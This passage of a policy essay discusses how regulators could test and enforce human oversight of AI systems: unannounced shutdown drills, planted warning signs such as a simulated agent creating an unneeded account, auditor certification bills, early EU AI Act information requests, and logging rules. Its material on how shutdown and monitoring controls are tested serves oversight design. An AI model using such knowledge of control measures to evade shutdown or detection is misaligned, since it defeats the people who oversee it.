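In a demonstration, the developer stops the model at an agreed time while an inspector watches. This tests the technology, but with the best engineers ready, so it can understate how long an unplanned shutdown would take. For example, a model might go offline in eight minutes in a demonstration on a Tuesday morning. In an unannounced drill at 3 am on a Sunday, the engineer on call might spend 25 minutes finding someone who can authorize the shutdown, and one cloud partner might not answer at all.

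A shutdown drill that begins with an order to stop does not test whether staff would notice a problem. To test that, an inspector could plant a warning sign, such as a simulated agent that creates an account it has no reason to create, and measure how long it takes someone to act. Slow detection also delayed OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach.

Unlike an oversight test, a shutdown test gives a result in minutes that an inspector can interpret without psychological theory. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority could presumably ask for a demonstration of a high-risk system's stop function.

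### Outside auditors

Several American measures would have outsiders check frontier model developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditors compare each developer's conduct with its own published framework, they will not flag a framework for omitting shutdown.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. A related bill, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors, a title almost anyone can currently claim.

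The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory doesn't break the law merely by ignoring its auditor.

An auditor can report only on what the client lets it examine. METR and Redwood Research faced this limit when they reviewed the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI. A law on audits should therefore specify the audit's scope and give auditors the right to see the logs.

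### Enforcement so far

No authority can fine anyone for breaching Article 14 yet, because its duties don't apply yet. Data protection authorities have acted on a similar failing. In 2021 Italy's Garante fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million. Foodinho's algorithms could exclude riders from work, and riders had no procedure for obtaining human intervention or contesting the result. The fine also covered other violations, so it doesn't show how large a penalty this failing alone would bring. In 2024 the Garante fined the company another €5 million, partly over the same safeguards, which suggests that the first fine did little to deter it.

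Enforcement for general-purpose models began in August 2026, when the Commission sent its first formal information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives a more plausible date of 24 August.

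The European Commission sent questions about safety to about ten companies and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty, according to Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms were among the recipients. The safety questions covered outside evaluations, protection of the models and monitoring after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The questions are not a finding that any company broke the law.

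It is also unclear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a provider that ignores one. But Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, that label means the company need not reply, though it must not mislead. The Commission's AI Office calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" (European Commission). They are a reasonable way to learn how companies control their models, but they give outsiders little basis for judging the results.

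### Can anyone enforce these duties?

Sceptics think that oversight duties are unenforceable because an inspector can't observe a reviewer's thinking, such as whether a loan officer considered a file or merely opened it. The enforcement record partly supports this view. The Garante could prove that Foodinho had no procedure, which is much easier than proving that an existing procedure is inadequate. The Amsterdam court found Uber's reviews merely symbolic, but only after drivers had fought the case through two courts.

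Securities regulators faced a similar difficulty and solved much of it by requiring specific controls and good records. The SEC could show from Knight Capital's records which controls were missing, without having to establish how attentive the firm's staff had been, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

The AI Act's logging rules could also help authorities check compliance. Under CEN's draft, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The Act lets companies delete logs after six months, so the records may be gone if an applicant learns of an error after nine. The draft would require a provider whose system could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. For biometric systems, the records also include who reviewed a match, so an authority could spot two officers who always confirm matches within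 three seconds of each other.

Logs of a CV-screening tool's scores would not show whether a recruiter had read the CV. A provider could also record how long each CV was open, but employees may reasonably object to being timed, and a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave a file open without reading it.

Airport security software tests screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether they notice. EU aviation rules set requirements for these systems. Screeners see planted threats far more often than real ones, which also helps keep them alert. An employer could test recruiters the same way, using fictitious applicants with deliberately wrong scores so that no real person suffers when a recruiter misses an error. This would measure oversight during ordinary work, which a one-off experiment can't do, and an authority could ask for the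 monthly results.
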